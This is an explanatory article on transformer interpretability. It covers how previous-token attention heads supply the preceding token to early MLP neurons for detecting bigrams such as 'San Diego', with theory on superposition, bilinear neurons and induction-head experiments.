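# How previous-token attention heads bring bigram information to early neurons

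## Why an early neuron needs attention to know the preceding token

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, passes text through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately, and its hidden units are the model's neurons. Some neurons in the early layers respond to one particular pair of adjacent words, for instance to "Diego" only when "San" comes before it. Such a neuron operates at the position of "Diego", so it needs attention to bring it information about "San" from the previous position. The usual explanation is that this is done by previous-token heads, which are components of the attention layers that put most of their attention on the position just before the current one.

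### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a family of four OpenAI models introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Frequent strings get their own token, and rare ones are split into several. The space before a word usually belongs to its token, so removing the space can change how the word is split. In an example from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), "Ralph" is a single token after a space but becomes "R" and "alph" without one. So the pairs that matter to a model include single words split in two as well as names like San Diego. In what follows, "San" and "Diego" count as one token each.

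The model then looks up every token in a table, the embedding matrix $W_E$, and gets a vector (a list of numbers) for it. The vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector for the position in the text, so that "Diego" at position $i$ starts out as

$$x_i = W_E[\text{Diego}] + p_i .$$

Other models leave out the second term. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that with rotary position embeddings, relative distance enters the attention scores directly and the input receives no position vector. In those models, the starting vector at "Diego" holds only the token.

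This vector starts the residual stream at that position. Every later component takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. Each token position has its own stream throughout the model.

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream at its position. Its pre-activation, the number it computes before its nonlinearity, is

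$$a = w \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_i) + b ,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned weights and LN is layer normalisation, a rescaling that uses only the numbers in $x_i$ itself. Now suppose that "San Diego" and "Juan Diego" each appear in a text, with "Diego" at the same position in both. Before any attention, $x_i$ is the same vector in the two cases, number for number, and $a$ is therefore the same too. No choice of $w$ changes this, and no amount of training does. The position vector is no help either, since it encodes how far into the text "Diego" stands and carries no trace of its neighbour.

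The passages that most activate a neuron can make it seem to respond to a pair of tokens when it responds only to the second. "Diego" follows "San" so often in English that the top passages for a neuron responding to "Diego" alone would be full of "San Diego", just like those for a neuron responding to the pair. To tell the two neurons apart, one has to change the first token and keep the second.

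### What an attention head moves

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), which follows the streams of a small model step by step, describes attention as the only point where information can cross from one stream to another. An attention layer has several heads that run independently and each add their result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues divide a head's work into three steps. The head first computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ for every position $j$. It then computes a weighted sum of these vectors for the current position $i$, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. Finally, it multiplies $r_i$ by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result, $W_O r_i$, to the stream.

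Take a head that, at "Diego", gives a weight of 0.9 to "San" and 0.1 to "Diego" itself. It adds

$$0.9\, W_O W_V\, x_{\text{San}} + 0.1\, W_O W_V\, x_{\text{Diego}}$$

to the stream at "Diego". With "Juan" in front, the first term would be a different vector. From this point on a neuron at "Diego" has something to work with: the token's own embedding, which has come down the direct path without any attention, and a transformed copy of the embedding of "San". It can combine the two through its input weights and its nonlinearity.

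The formula has two parts that can be studied separately. The QK circuit, $W_Q^T W_K$, compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each candidate position, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head adds to the residual stream for a given source token. Elhage and colleagues stress that, for a given attention weight, a source token's effect depends only on that token.

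To supply a pair-detecting neuron, a head's QK circuit must therefore select the preceding position, and its OV circuit must preserve which token was there. A head can do the first without the second. In models slightly larger than the ones they analysed, Elhage and colleagues often observed heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. Such a head could give a neuron at "Diego" a little information about the grammar of what came before, but it would not distinguish "San" from another word with the same grammatical traits.

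A QK circuit can select the preceding position fairly easily. With sinusoidal position vectors, a shift by one position is a rotation, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key weights can contain that rotation. Rotary embeddings build the offset directly into the attention score. In either design, the scores can also depend on the tokens, because the QK circuit acts on vectors that contain token information.

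Attention in these models never carries information from later tokens to earlier ones, so the stream at "San" receives nothing from "Diego", and the pair can first be detected at "Diego". A head can also read only what earlier streams contain at its own depth, a limit that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls counterintuitive. A first-layer head reading from "San" gets only that token's embedding, plus a position vector if the model uses one. In later layers, the stream at "San" may already include information from the words before it, so a head that copies from it may carry over information about more than that one token.

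### Two senses of "bigram"

A bigram is an ordered pair of adjacent tokens, but interpretability researchers use the word for two different computations. In pair detection, a neuron at "Diego" may respond to the preceding "San", which requires attention for the reasons just given. In next-token bigram prediction, the model may raise the probability at "San" that "Diego" comes next, and it needs only the current token to do this.

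A model with no layers can make next-token bigram predictions. Elhage and colleagues analyse this case, in which the model multiplies the embedding by an output matrix, $W_U W_E$, to score every possible next token. Because no information moves between positions, the model can at best approximate how often each token follows the current one in the training text. In their example, "Obama" is likely to follow "Barack". The same term appears in every deeper transformer as the direct path from embedding to output.

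The usual notation makes the two senses easy to confuse. Researchers write a next-token bigram prediction as $P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})$, where $w_{i-1}$ is the current token and $w_i$ is the next one. The subscript $i-1$ makes the prediction appear to require looking back at an earlier token.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for these predictions inside full-sized trained models. They froze a model's weights and learned a mask that keeps some of them and sets the rest to zero. They trained the mask to bring the model's output close to the next-token bigram probabilities while keeping as few weights as possible. In all eight models they tested, from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, the best subnetwork's surprisals (the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next) had a correlation above 0.95 with those from the bigram probabilities. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of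 the weights outside the embeddings, or about 1.4 million of 806 million, were enough for a correlation of 0.959.

These weights are mostly in MLPs. At the last checkpoint (saved stage of training) of Pythia 1B, the MLPs of all layers hold 82.1% of the subnetwork, and the first MLP holds more than any other single layer. Removing the subnetwork from the full model badly damages its predictions, while removing a random set of weights of the same size and distribution barely affects them.

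The mask was trained toward a target that does not depend on the preceding token, so this result is not evidence of pair detectors, even though it involves an early layer, an MLP and bigrams. At "Diego", the target probabilities are the same after "San" as after "Juan", so training gave the subnetwork no reason to keep weights that tell the two apart. Chang and Bergen similarly explain that only 6.3% of the subnetwork lies in query and key matrices because a bigram prediction "has no reason to look back to previous tokens". Another 11.6% lies in value and output matrices. They suggest that these weights may store facts about which token follows which, or may keep the subnetwork's activity close to the full model's. Neither suggestion involves a head that fetches the preceding token.

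The result is not evidence against previous-token heads either, because a mask trained this way removes anything that next-token bigram prediction doesn't need, including pair detection. The concentration in the first MLP also calls for some caution, because Chang and Bergen found the same concentration when they searched an untrained model with random weights. They suspect that the architecture and training objective together favour that layer, perhaps because gradients are larger there.

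### When the first MLP can receive the preceding token

Attention has to come before the neuron in the order of computation, and models differ in how they arrange this. In GPT-2 the two parts of a layer run one after the other. Radford and colleagues mention a layer normalisation at the input of each sub-block but print no formula for the whole. The code is explicit. In the block function that thomwolf (2019), in *GPT-2 TensorFlow block class*, reproduces, the model adds the attention output to the stream and only then passes the stream to the MLP:

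$$y = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)), \qquad z = y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(y)).$$

The input to GPT-2's first MLP includes the output of the first attention layer. If an attention head in layer 0, the first layer, copies information about "San" to the position of "Diego", a neuron in the same layer can respond to the pair.

Pythia works differently. It is a suite of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, made for research on how language models develop during training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, report that all of its models use rotary embeddings and run attention and MLP in parallel. They took the parallel design from earlier models, one of which Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, describe with a formula:

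$$z = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x)).$$

Both parts take the same $x$. (Black and colleagues meant to use one shared normalisation but used two because of an oversight in their code. This makes no difference to what the MLP receives.) They chose this design for speed, citing a 15% gain in training throughput from an earlier codebase. Biderman and colleagues adopted it even for their small models, against the common advice to reserve it for models above 6 billion parameters.

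At the token "Diego", the first MLP of a Pythia model receives only the embedding of "Diego", with no information about position. Its output therefore depends only on the current token, and a table with one row per vocabulary token could replace the whole MLP. Neurons can first respond to "San Diego" in layer 1, where the input includes the output of layer 0's attention heads. The smallest Pythia has six layers, so its neurons can detect pairs in only five of them. The first MLP of Pythia 1B, which contains the largest share of Chang and Bergen's subnetwork, cannot use the preceding token however the model is trained.

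All the information about "San" in the stream at "Diego" comes through attention, however short the added vector is. *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023) defends the parallel design on the ground that an attention layer's output is small compared with the stream it joins, so an MLP loses little by not receiving it. That may hold for overall performance, but not for recognizing pairs, which requires the information that attention adds. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), a study of words split by the tokenizer, describes a case in which attention in layer 1 adds a small signal specific to the first token, and the MLP of the same layer uses it to assemble the word.

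The order of computation determines the earliest layer at which a neuron can respond to a pair of tokens, but not which heads supply the preceding token. One head that attends to the previous position might supply nearly all of the information, or several local heads, which attend to the last few positions, might each supply part of it. Their contribution may or may not depend on how familiar the pair is. "San Diego" is common in English text, while "San Thursday" is presumably very rare or absent. If a head attends by position alone, it adds the same vector for "San" in both cases, and any difference in response must arise later, in the neurons. If the tokens also influence the attention weights, the head itself may add more information about "San" at "Diego" than at "Thursday".

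## Theory: how a neuron can detect a pair from what a head delivers

### The pre-activation as a sum

Take a neuron in GPT-2's first MLP, at a position where the current token is $b$ and the preceding token is $a$. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the input vector and divides by its standard deviation. For any one input the divisor is just a number, which one can fold into the weights. With a single head, the pre-activation is then a sum of four terms:

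$$n(a,b) = \underbrace{d(b)}_{\text{direct path}} + \underbrace{A\,v(a)}_{\text{preceding token}} + \underbrace{\textstyle\sum_j A_j\,v(t_j)}_{\text{other attended tokens}} + \underbrace{\beta}_{\text{bias}}$$

The direct path $d(b)$ is the neuron's response to the current token's own embedding. $A$ is the attention weight on the preceding token, and $v(a) = w \cdot W_O W_V x_a$ is what that token would add to the neuron if it had all of the head's attention. The sum covers every other token the head attends to, including $b$ itself. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, and each of them adds its own version of the two middle terms. (The divisor does vary between inputs, so the split is slightly inexact when one compares two different pairs.)

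A head's "contribution" to the neuron can mean three different things here:

1. The attention weight $A$.
2. The weighted amount $A\,v(a)$ that the head adds to the pre-activation on account of the preceding token. For the head as a whole, one adds the amounts from the other attended tokens.
3. The removal effect, which is the change in the neuron when a researcher deletes the head's output or replaces it with an average over many texts.

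Deleting a first-layer head changes a first-layer neuron's pre-activation by the head's full weighted contribution, apart from the shift in the divisor. The neuron's output can change by much less, because the neuron applies a nonlinearity to the pre-activation.

### A neuron for "San Diego"

Suppose that the head always gives the preceding position an attention weight of 1. Let "San" contribute 2.0 through the head and "Diego" 1.0 through the direct path, let the bias be −2.0, and let all other tokens contribute nothing. "San Diego" then gives $2.0 + 1.0 - 2.0 = 1.0$. "San Thursday" gives 0 and "Juan Diego" gives −1.0. The nonlinearity in most theoretical work is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and with it the neuron is active for "San Diego" alone. (GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed relative.)

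The neuron is an AND gate built from addition and a threshold. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, give the textbook form, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) = x_1 \wedge x_2 .$$

Nothing in the head has to depend on the pair for this to work.

The three meanings of contribution give different results here. At "Juan Diego" the attention weight is 1, but the weighted amount is 0 because the neuron doesn't respond to "Juan". At both "San Diego" and "San Thursday" the attention weight is 1 and the weighted amount is 2.0. Yet deleting the head lowers the neuron's output from 1.0 to 0 at "San Diego" and changes nothing at "San Thursday", where the output was already 0. A researcher who measured only how deleting the head changes the output would conclude that the head treats the familiar pair differently,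 although it does the same thing for both.

Trouble starts when the neuron has to respond to a second pair. Give "Hong" a contribution of 2.0 through the head and "Kong" 1.0 through the direct path. "Hong Kong" now gives 1.0, as intended, but so do "San Kong" and "Hong Diego". Other numbers don't help. As long as the pre-activation is one function of the preceding token plus another function of the current token,

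$$n(\text{San, Diego}) + n(\text{Hong, Kong}) = n(\text{San, Kong}) + n(\text{Hong, Diego}) ,$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the two real names are above the threshold, at least one of the false pairs must be as well. The number of false pairs also grows quickly. A neuron built this way for ten pairs with no tokens in common responds to a hundred combinations, ninety of them wrong.

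### Attention that depends on the pair

The equation fails if the attention weight depends on both tokens, because then $A\,v(a)$ is no longer a function of the preceding token alone. Say the head gives "San" a weight of 0.9 when the current token is "Diego". The pre-activation is $0.9 \times 2.0 + 1.0 - 2.0 = 0.8$, before counting the remaining tenth of the attention. If that tenth falls on filler tokens worth −0.5 each at full attention, the result is 0.75. At "Kong" the head gives "San" only 0.3, and the other 0.7 goes to filler:

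$$0.3 \times 2.0 + 0.7 \times (-0.5) + 1.0 - 2.0 = -0.75 .$$

The neuron stays inactive for "San Kong". With these numbers it becomes active once the weight on "San" passes 0.6, so the weight doesn't have to be precise. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.9 also takes only a moderate increase in the score. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so with the competing scores held fixed, the increase is $\ln 21$, or about 3.0.

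Removal effects are misleading here as well. At "San Kong" the head as a whole raises the pre-activation from −1.0 to −0.75. Deleting the head therefore doesn't change the neuron's output, which is zero either way, even though the head's low attention to "San" is what keeps the neuron inactive. To discover this, a researcher would have to leave the head in place and force its attention onto "San".

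A trained head's attention may lie anywhere on a scale from fixed to pair-dependent. Researchers have measured where head 0.7 of GPT-2 small falls on this scale, and one can compute a head's pair preferences from its QK weights.

The size of a head's queries and keys limits how finely it can discriminate between token pairs. The 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 small form about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. If we ignore position, a head's scores for these pairs form a table with one row per current token and one column per preceding token. Each entry is the dot product of a query and a key with 64 numbers each, so the table has a rank of at most 64. About 6.4 million numbers determine all 2.5 billion entries, and the head computes those numbers from the embeddings with only 98,304 query and key weights.

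A low-rank head can still be selective. If all the tokens lie on a circle, with each token's key pointing to its own position and its query pointing to the position of its one partner, two dimensions are enough for every token to score highest with the right partner. But with 50,257 tokens on the circle, the wrong partner next door scores lower by less than one part in a hundred million, and a softmax of ordinary sharpness would not separate the two. Sixty-four dimensions leave far more room, but they still can't hold an arbitrary table of pairs. Tokens with similar embeddings get similar queries and keys, so some unseen pairs must score like known ones. For example, a head that attends from "Diego" to "San" and from "Angeles" to "Los" would probably attend from "Diego" to "Los" as well, even if "Los Diego" never occurred in GPT-2's training text. Pair-dependent attention can therefore be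 a coarse filter, and the MLP has to do the rest of the sorting.

### Many pairs on few neurons

Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, far fewer than the number of common word pairs in English, so it cannot give every pair its own neuron. The example above shows what goes wrong when one neuron serves several pairs. The layer can instead spread each pair over many neurons, so that their joint activity identifies it. This is a case of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, credit Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni with posing the computational version of the problem, namely how few neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of many pairs of inputs at once.

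Hänni and colleagues start with the most demanding task, the AND of every possible pair among $m$ inputs. Each neuron reads a small random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active when at least two inputs in its subset are on. For a neuron that reads both members of a pair, the pre-activation is

$$-1 + b_{1} + b_{2} + \sum_{k \neq 1,2} b_k ,$$

where each $b$ is 1 if that input is on and 0 if it is off, and the last sum runs over the rest of the neuron's subset. That sum is the interference. To read off whether the pair is present, one averages the outputs of all neurons that read both of its members.

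An illustrative example shows why averaging helps. Suppose there are four inputs, "San" and "Hong" as preceding tokens and "Diego" and "Kong" as current tokens, and each of 3,072 neurons reads each input with probability 0.1. About 31 neurons read both "San" and "Diego". When the text is "San Diego", all 31 output 1, so their average is 1. When it is "San Kong", only the roughly three that also read "Kong" are active, and the average is near 0.1. When it is "Hong Kong", only those that also read both "Hong" and "Kong" are active, and the average is about 0.01. Individual neurons still respond to false pairs, but a later component that reads the average can distinguish the pairs without using the attention pattern.

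The averages vary by chance, so among millions of pairs some overlap far more than this. In the proof sketch by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron reads an input with probability $\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs and $d$ is the number of neurons. If at most $s$ inputs are on at once, the read-off error is of order $s^2 \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$ when one member of the pair is present, and of order $s^3 \log^4 m/d$ when neither is. Keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ then requires about $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ neurons, which grows very slowly with $m$. Pair detection suits this scheme because there is exactly one preceding and one current token. If heads also deliver tokens from further back, $s$ and the error both rise.

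In GPT-2 the inputs overlap, because a 768-dimensional stream has to carry 50,257 tokens in two roles. Hänni and colleagues handle this by approximately reading each input out of the stream with its own vector, then applying the same layer. The required width rises to order $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, again up to logarithmic factors.

Those factors are enormous at realistic sizes. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that $\log_2^8 m$ alone is about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ for a million inputs. The recipe can't be applied to GPT-2 small at all, because with about 100,000 inputs and 3,072 neurons, the prescribed probability $\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$ is roughly 2.4 (with natural logarithms), which is greater than 1. So the theorem shows that sharing can work in principle but doesn't estimate how many bigrams this layer can hold.

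Adler and Shavit give an upper bound on how many pairs a network can compute. If a network has to compute a chosen list of $m'$ pairs, its weights must determine which of the very many possible lists that is. A counting argument shows that this takes at least on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits. For layers with $n$ neurons and $n \times n$ weights of fixed precision, the number of detectors is therefore at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$. If we set the bound's unstated constant to 1 and ignore that GPT-2's weight matrices are not square, 3,072 neurons could compute about 800,000 pairs. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is thousands of times smaller than the 2.5 billion possible ordered pairs. An MLP of this size may have room for many bigrams, but it can't have an independently chosen response to every one.

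Hänni and colleagues detect all pairs with fewer neurons than this bound seems to allow, but their task is different. Their layer is one fixed function with no list of pairs to store, and the read-off vectors outside the layer contain the information about which pair is which. Adler and Shavit require the outputs to be in superposition too, so that the next layer can use them.

They also give a construction that comes close to their bound. Each pair on the list gets its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and both of its tokens feed that set. "San Kong" half-activates the sets for "San Diego" and "Hong Kong", and with a bias of −1 only neurons in both sets respond. A further step averages over each set, and a threshold removes the remaining noise. In a transformer, later layers would have to do this averaging and thresholding.

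Output channels work well for tokens that belong to few pairs. Adler and Shavit set the cutoff at $m'^{1/4}$ pairs per token, which is about 32 for a list of a million pairs. "Kong" probably falls below it, while "the" is far above. For tokens above the cutoff they use input channels, as in the random subsets described earlier. Each token has one reusable set of neurons, and the overlap of two sets marks a pair. In a network that handled bigrams this way, some neurons would appear tied to a handful of pairs, and others would respond to a jumble of tokens. The construction makes no errors, but its proof assumes that only a few inputs are on at once, and the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of active inputs.

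All of this work treats a token as present or absent, but a head delivers "San" multiplied by an attention weight, which may be 0.9 in one context and 0.3 in another. This variation matters because Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable by a plane, with a tiny margin, and still have an AND that no MLP layer makes separable. A neuron that combines "San" with "Diego" needs the "San" signal to arrive at a fairly constant strength, which is easier for a head with fixed attention to provide.

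There is some evidence from toy models that training finds such codes. Shi and colleagues report that Adler and two co-authors used the signs of the weights to identify output channels in small networks trained on AND formulas. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy model that was trained on the all-pairs task and learned a dense circuit with binary weights, in which many neurons take part in every read-off. Freezing the first layer at random values and training only the rest produced a similar pattern of read-offs, but the loss was worse by a constant factor. The paper predicts that such clean binary weights won't appear outside toy models.

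The training objective also matters. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. Under squared error, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. Under fourth-power error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it shared its neurons, with each input using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving ten to twelve inputs. This is weak evidence about bigrams, since language models train on a different loss and bigrams differ widely in frequency, but it shows that a trained network short of neurons can leave some features out altogether.

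Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough MLP with random Gaussian weights and no bias makes every pairwise AND of its inputs linearly readable. The read-off adds up the neurons to which both inputs contribute with the same sign and subtracts those where the signs differ. When both inputs are present, their contributions reinforce each other in the same-sign neurons and partly cancel in the others, so the ReLU lets more through in the neurons that are added than in those that are subtracted. A researcher could therefore fit a successful linear read-off for "San Diego" to an MLP that never learned anything about San Diego. To show that a trained model uses the pair, the researcher has to change the neurons' activity and measure the effect downstream.

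### Multiplying the two tokens

A neuron that multiplies its inputs can reject "San Kong" without pair-dependent attention and without help from other neurons. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, study bilinear MLPs, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input and outputs their product:

$$g(x) = (w \cdot x)(u \cdot x) = x^T (w u^T)\, x .$$

They call the matrix $w u^T$ an interaction matrix, since its entries state how strongly each pair of input coordinates interacts. Now let the input be $x = p_a + e_b$, where $p_a$ is what the head delivers about the preceding token and $e_b$ is the embedding of the current one. Leaving out layer normalisation, the product expands to

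$$g = (w \cdot p_a)(u \cdot p_a) + (w \cdot e_b)(u \cdot e_b) + \big[(w \cdot p_a)(u \cdot e_b) + (w \cdot e_b)(u \cdot p_a)\big] .$$

The first term depends only on the preceding token, the second depends only on the current token, and the bracket contains everything that depends on the combination. Since $p_a$ is the attention weight times $W_O W_V x_a$, anyone with the model's weights can compute the bracket for every pair in the vocabulary, up to that attention weight, without running the model on any text.

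Suppose that $w$ reads only the delivered part, with +1 for "San" and −1 for "Hong", and $u$ reads only the current token, with +1 for "Diego" and −1 for "Kong". The neuron then outputs +1 for the real names "San Diego" and "Hong Kong", and −1 for "San Kong" and "Hong Diego". One neuron can't separate many more pairs this way. If "Los" and "Angeles" are also assigned +1, the neuron outputs +1 for "San Angeles" too.

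In ordinary MLPs, such as those in GPT-2 and Pythia, no single matrix captures how two inputs combine, because the nonlinearities bring in interactions that Pearce and colleagues describe as "typically of all orders". Their method's main results so far are on small image classifiers. They combined the interaction matrices of a whole layer into one matrix per handwritten digit, and keeping only its ten most important eigenvectors lowered accuracy by less than one percent. For language, they report preliminary results on small models trained on children's stories. They also found that TinyLlama-1.1B, which has a related gated design, can become bilinear through fine-tuning. They have not tested whether bigram detectors in such a model could be identified from its weights.

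### The interaction contrast

The equation that ruled out a clean neuron for two names also provides a test. Take two preceding tokens $a$ and $a'$ and two current tokens $b$ and $b'$, measure the neuron on all four combinations, and compute

$$C = n(a,b) - n(a',b) - n(a,b') + n(a',b') .$$

This is the interaction contrast. Any amount that depends on only one of the two tokens appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving the neuron's response to the pair itself. For a bilinear neuron with fixed attention, the contrast removes the first two terms of the expansion and keeps only the bracketed term.

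With $a$ = "San", $b$ = "Diego", $a'$ = "Hong" and $b'$ = "Kong", the neurons described so far give these values. For pair-dependent attention, "Hong Diego" gets the same weights as "San Kong", and "Hong Kong" gets the same weights as "San Diego".

| Neuron | San Diego | Hong Diego | San Kong | Hong Kong | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention, before or after the ReLU | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
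| Pair-dependent attention, pre-activation | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Pair-dependent attention, after the ReLU | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Bilinear neuron | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

A nonlinearity alone can also produce a contrast. In the example of the neuron with fixed attention, suppose "Juan" and "Thursday" replace "Hong" and "Kong" as the alternatives to "San" and "Diego". The pre-activations are 1.0 for "San Diego", −1.0 for "Juan Diego", 0 for "San Thursday" and −2.0 for "Juan Thursday", so their contrast is exactly 0. After the ReLU the values are 1.0, 0, 0 and 0, and the contrast is 1.0. With GELU it is about 0.95. The whole interaction comes from the threshold, since the head does nothing specific to the pair. If the bias were 0 instead of −2.0, none of the four pre-activations would be negative, so the ReLU would leave them unchanged and the contrast would stay 0.

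The choice of comparison tokens matters for the same reason. The shared neuron passes the test against "Juan" and "Thursday" but fails it against "Hong" and "Kong". Comparison tokens from unrelated pairs show that the neuron responds only when both the first and second tokens are suitable. Only tokens from another bigram that the neuron responds to can show whether it also responds to mixtures of the two bigrams.

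In a first-layer neuron, a contrast in the pre-activation must come from attention weights that depend on both tokens or from the divisor in layer normalisation, because the MLP's nonlinearity has not acted yet. A researcher can separate these sources by holding the divisor fixed and then also forcing the heads to use the same attention weights for all four pairs. If the contrast disappears only at the second step, it came from the attention weights. In later layers the result is harder to interpret, because the residual stream may already contain the output of pair detectors in earlier layers.

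## Controlled small models: how the role of previous-token heads was identified

Researchers first worked out what previous-token heads do by studying transformers without neurons. Elhage and colleagues removed the MLPs and trained models with zero, one or two layers of attention, usually with twelve heads per layer. In these models, one can multiply the weight matrices to see how each token affects each prediction. The models add position information only to the queries and keys, not to the residual stream, so a first-layer head can write information only about the tokens it attends to.

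### What one layer can express

In a one-layer model, the score for a possible next token $c$ after the current token $b$ is

$$\ell(c) = D(b,c) + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_j\, O^h(t_j, c) .$$

$D$ is the table of next-token bigram predictions from the direct path. $A^h_j$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to the token $t_j$, and $O^h$ lists how much each attended token raises or lowers each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as next-token bigram prediction plus "skip-trigrams". In a skip-trigram, written A … B C, a head at B attends to an earlier A and makes C more likely. A can be anywhere before B, including directly before it.

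Most heads in these models copy. By one summary of the weights, 10 of 12 make the tokens they attend to more likely to come next. A few heads attend mainly by position, and one of these attends to either the current or the preceding token. So a one-layer model already has something close to a previous-token head, but the head's output goes straight into the prediction. If such a head always attends to the preceding token $a$, the score is $D(b,c) + O(a,c)$. This sum has a separate term for each token, so it has the same weakness as the neuron that couldn't distinguish "San Diego" from "San Kong".

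Attention that depends on the tokens helps only partly. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its attention weight depends on "keep" and the current word, its output depends on "keep" and the next word, and no part of the head depends on all three words. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in trained weights.

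### The head behind the induction circuit

In a two-layer model, the second layer can read the head's output. Suppose that "San Diego" appears in a text and "San" appears again later. Two-layer models learn to predict "Diego" at this point with what Elhage and colleagues call an induction head, which attends from the second "San" back to the earlier "Diego" and copies it. To find the right position, the induction head needs a key at "Diego" that encodes that "San" came before. A first-layer head must have written this information there, just as it must for a neuron that detects the pair.

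Elhage and colleagues found the first-layer head by combining its attention pattern with a measurement on the weights. For each pair of heads, they calculated how strongly the second-layer head $h_2$ uses the output of the first-layer head $h_1$ when it forms its keys:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F} .$$

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio measures K-composition and is large when $h_1$ writes in the directions from which $h_2$ builds its keys. The final score is this ratio minus the value expected for random matrices. In the two-layer model studied, one first-layer head stood out. It attended mostly to the preceding token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back.

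Their diagram of these scores later turned out to be wrong. A bug had made the code compute a different quantity, which responds strongly to the induction pattern and filters out other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but even in this small model, two of the induction heads also get part of their information from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

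A high composition score shows that one head uses another's output, but not what information it uses. To identify that information, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices along the whole path from the tokens to the attention score. This gives a table of how much each combination of the current token and the token before the attended position raises or lowers the score. If the head matches identical tokens, the table should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and it did for every induction head. They had selected these heads by the size of their composition, which doesn't favour either sign, so the selection did not guarantee this result. The positive eigenvalues suggest that the previous-token head preserves the identity of the preceding token well enough for a later component to recognise it.

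They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Most adjacent pairs in such a sequence have presumably never occurred in the training text, so this previous-token head can deliver the preceding token even when the pair is unfamiliar, though it might do so more weakly. A weak copy could be enough for an induction head, because the correct position only has to score higher than the other positions in the same text.

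### Criteria and a causal test

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, extended the work to 34 transformers, including large ones with MLPs. They introduced a previous-token score, which later researchers have used to pick out these heads. A score of this kind averages the weight that a head gives to the preceding position:

$$s_h = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=2}^{T} A^h_{i,\,i-1} .$$

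The average doesn't show how the weight varies from pair to pair. A head that always gives 0.5 to the preceding token gets the same score as one that gives 0.9 for half of the pairs and 0.1 for the rest, but only the second head could be giving familiar pairs special treatment.

Attention weights can also be misleading because heads often attend to a default token when no other token is relevant. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector at that position, which is small for default tokens. The product indicates the size of the vector the head moves from that position.

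Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that keys receive the preceding token directly, without a first-layer head. This changed whether and when induction heads could form, and in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as a text goes on, shifted in the same way. This supports the view that previous-token heads supply the induction circuit with the preceding token itself, since another source of that token can replace the head.

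*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports a more direct test on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The post identifies head 0.0 as the previous-token head from its attention patterns. At some tokens, though, the head attended to the current position, and at "Barcelona" it attended substantially to the marker that opens the text.

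They then replaced parts of the computation with values from an unrelated text and measured how much the loss rose on tokens where induction tends to help. Replacing all of the induction heads' inputs raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They scored every other experiment by how much of this increase it avoided.

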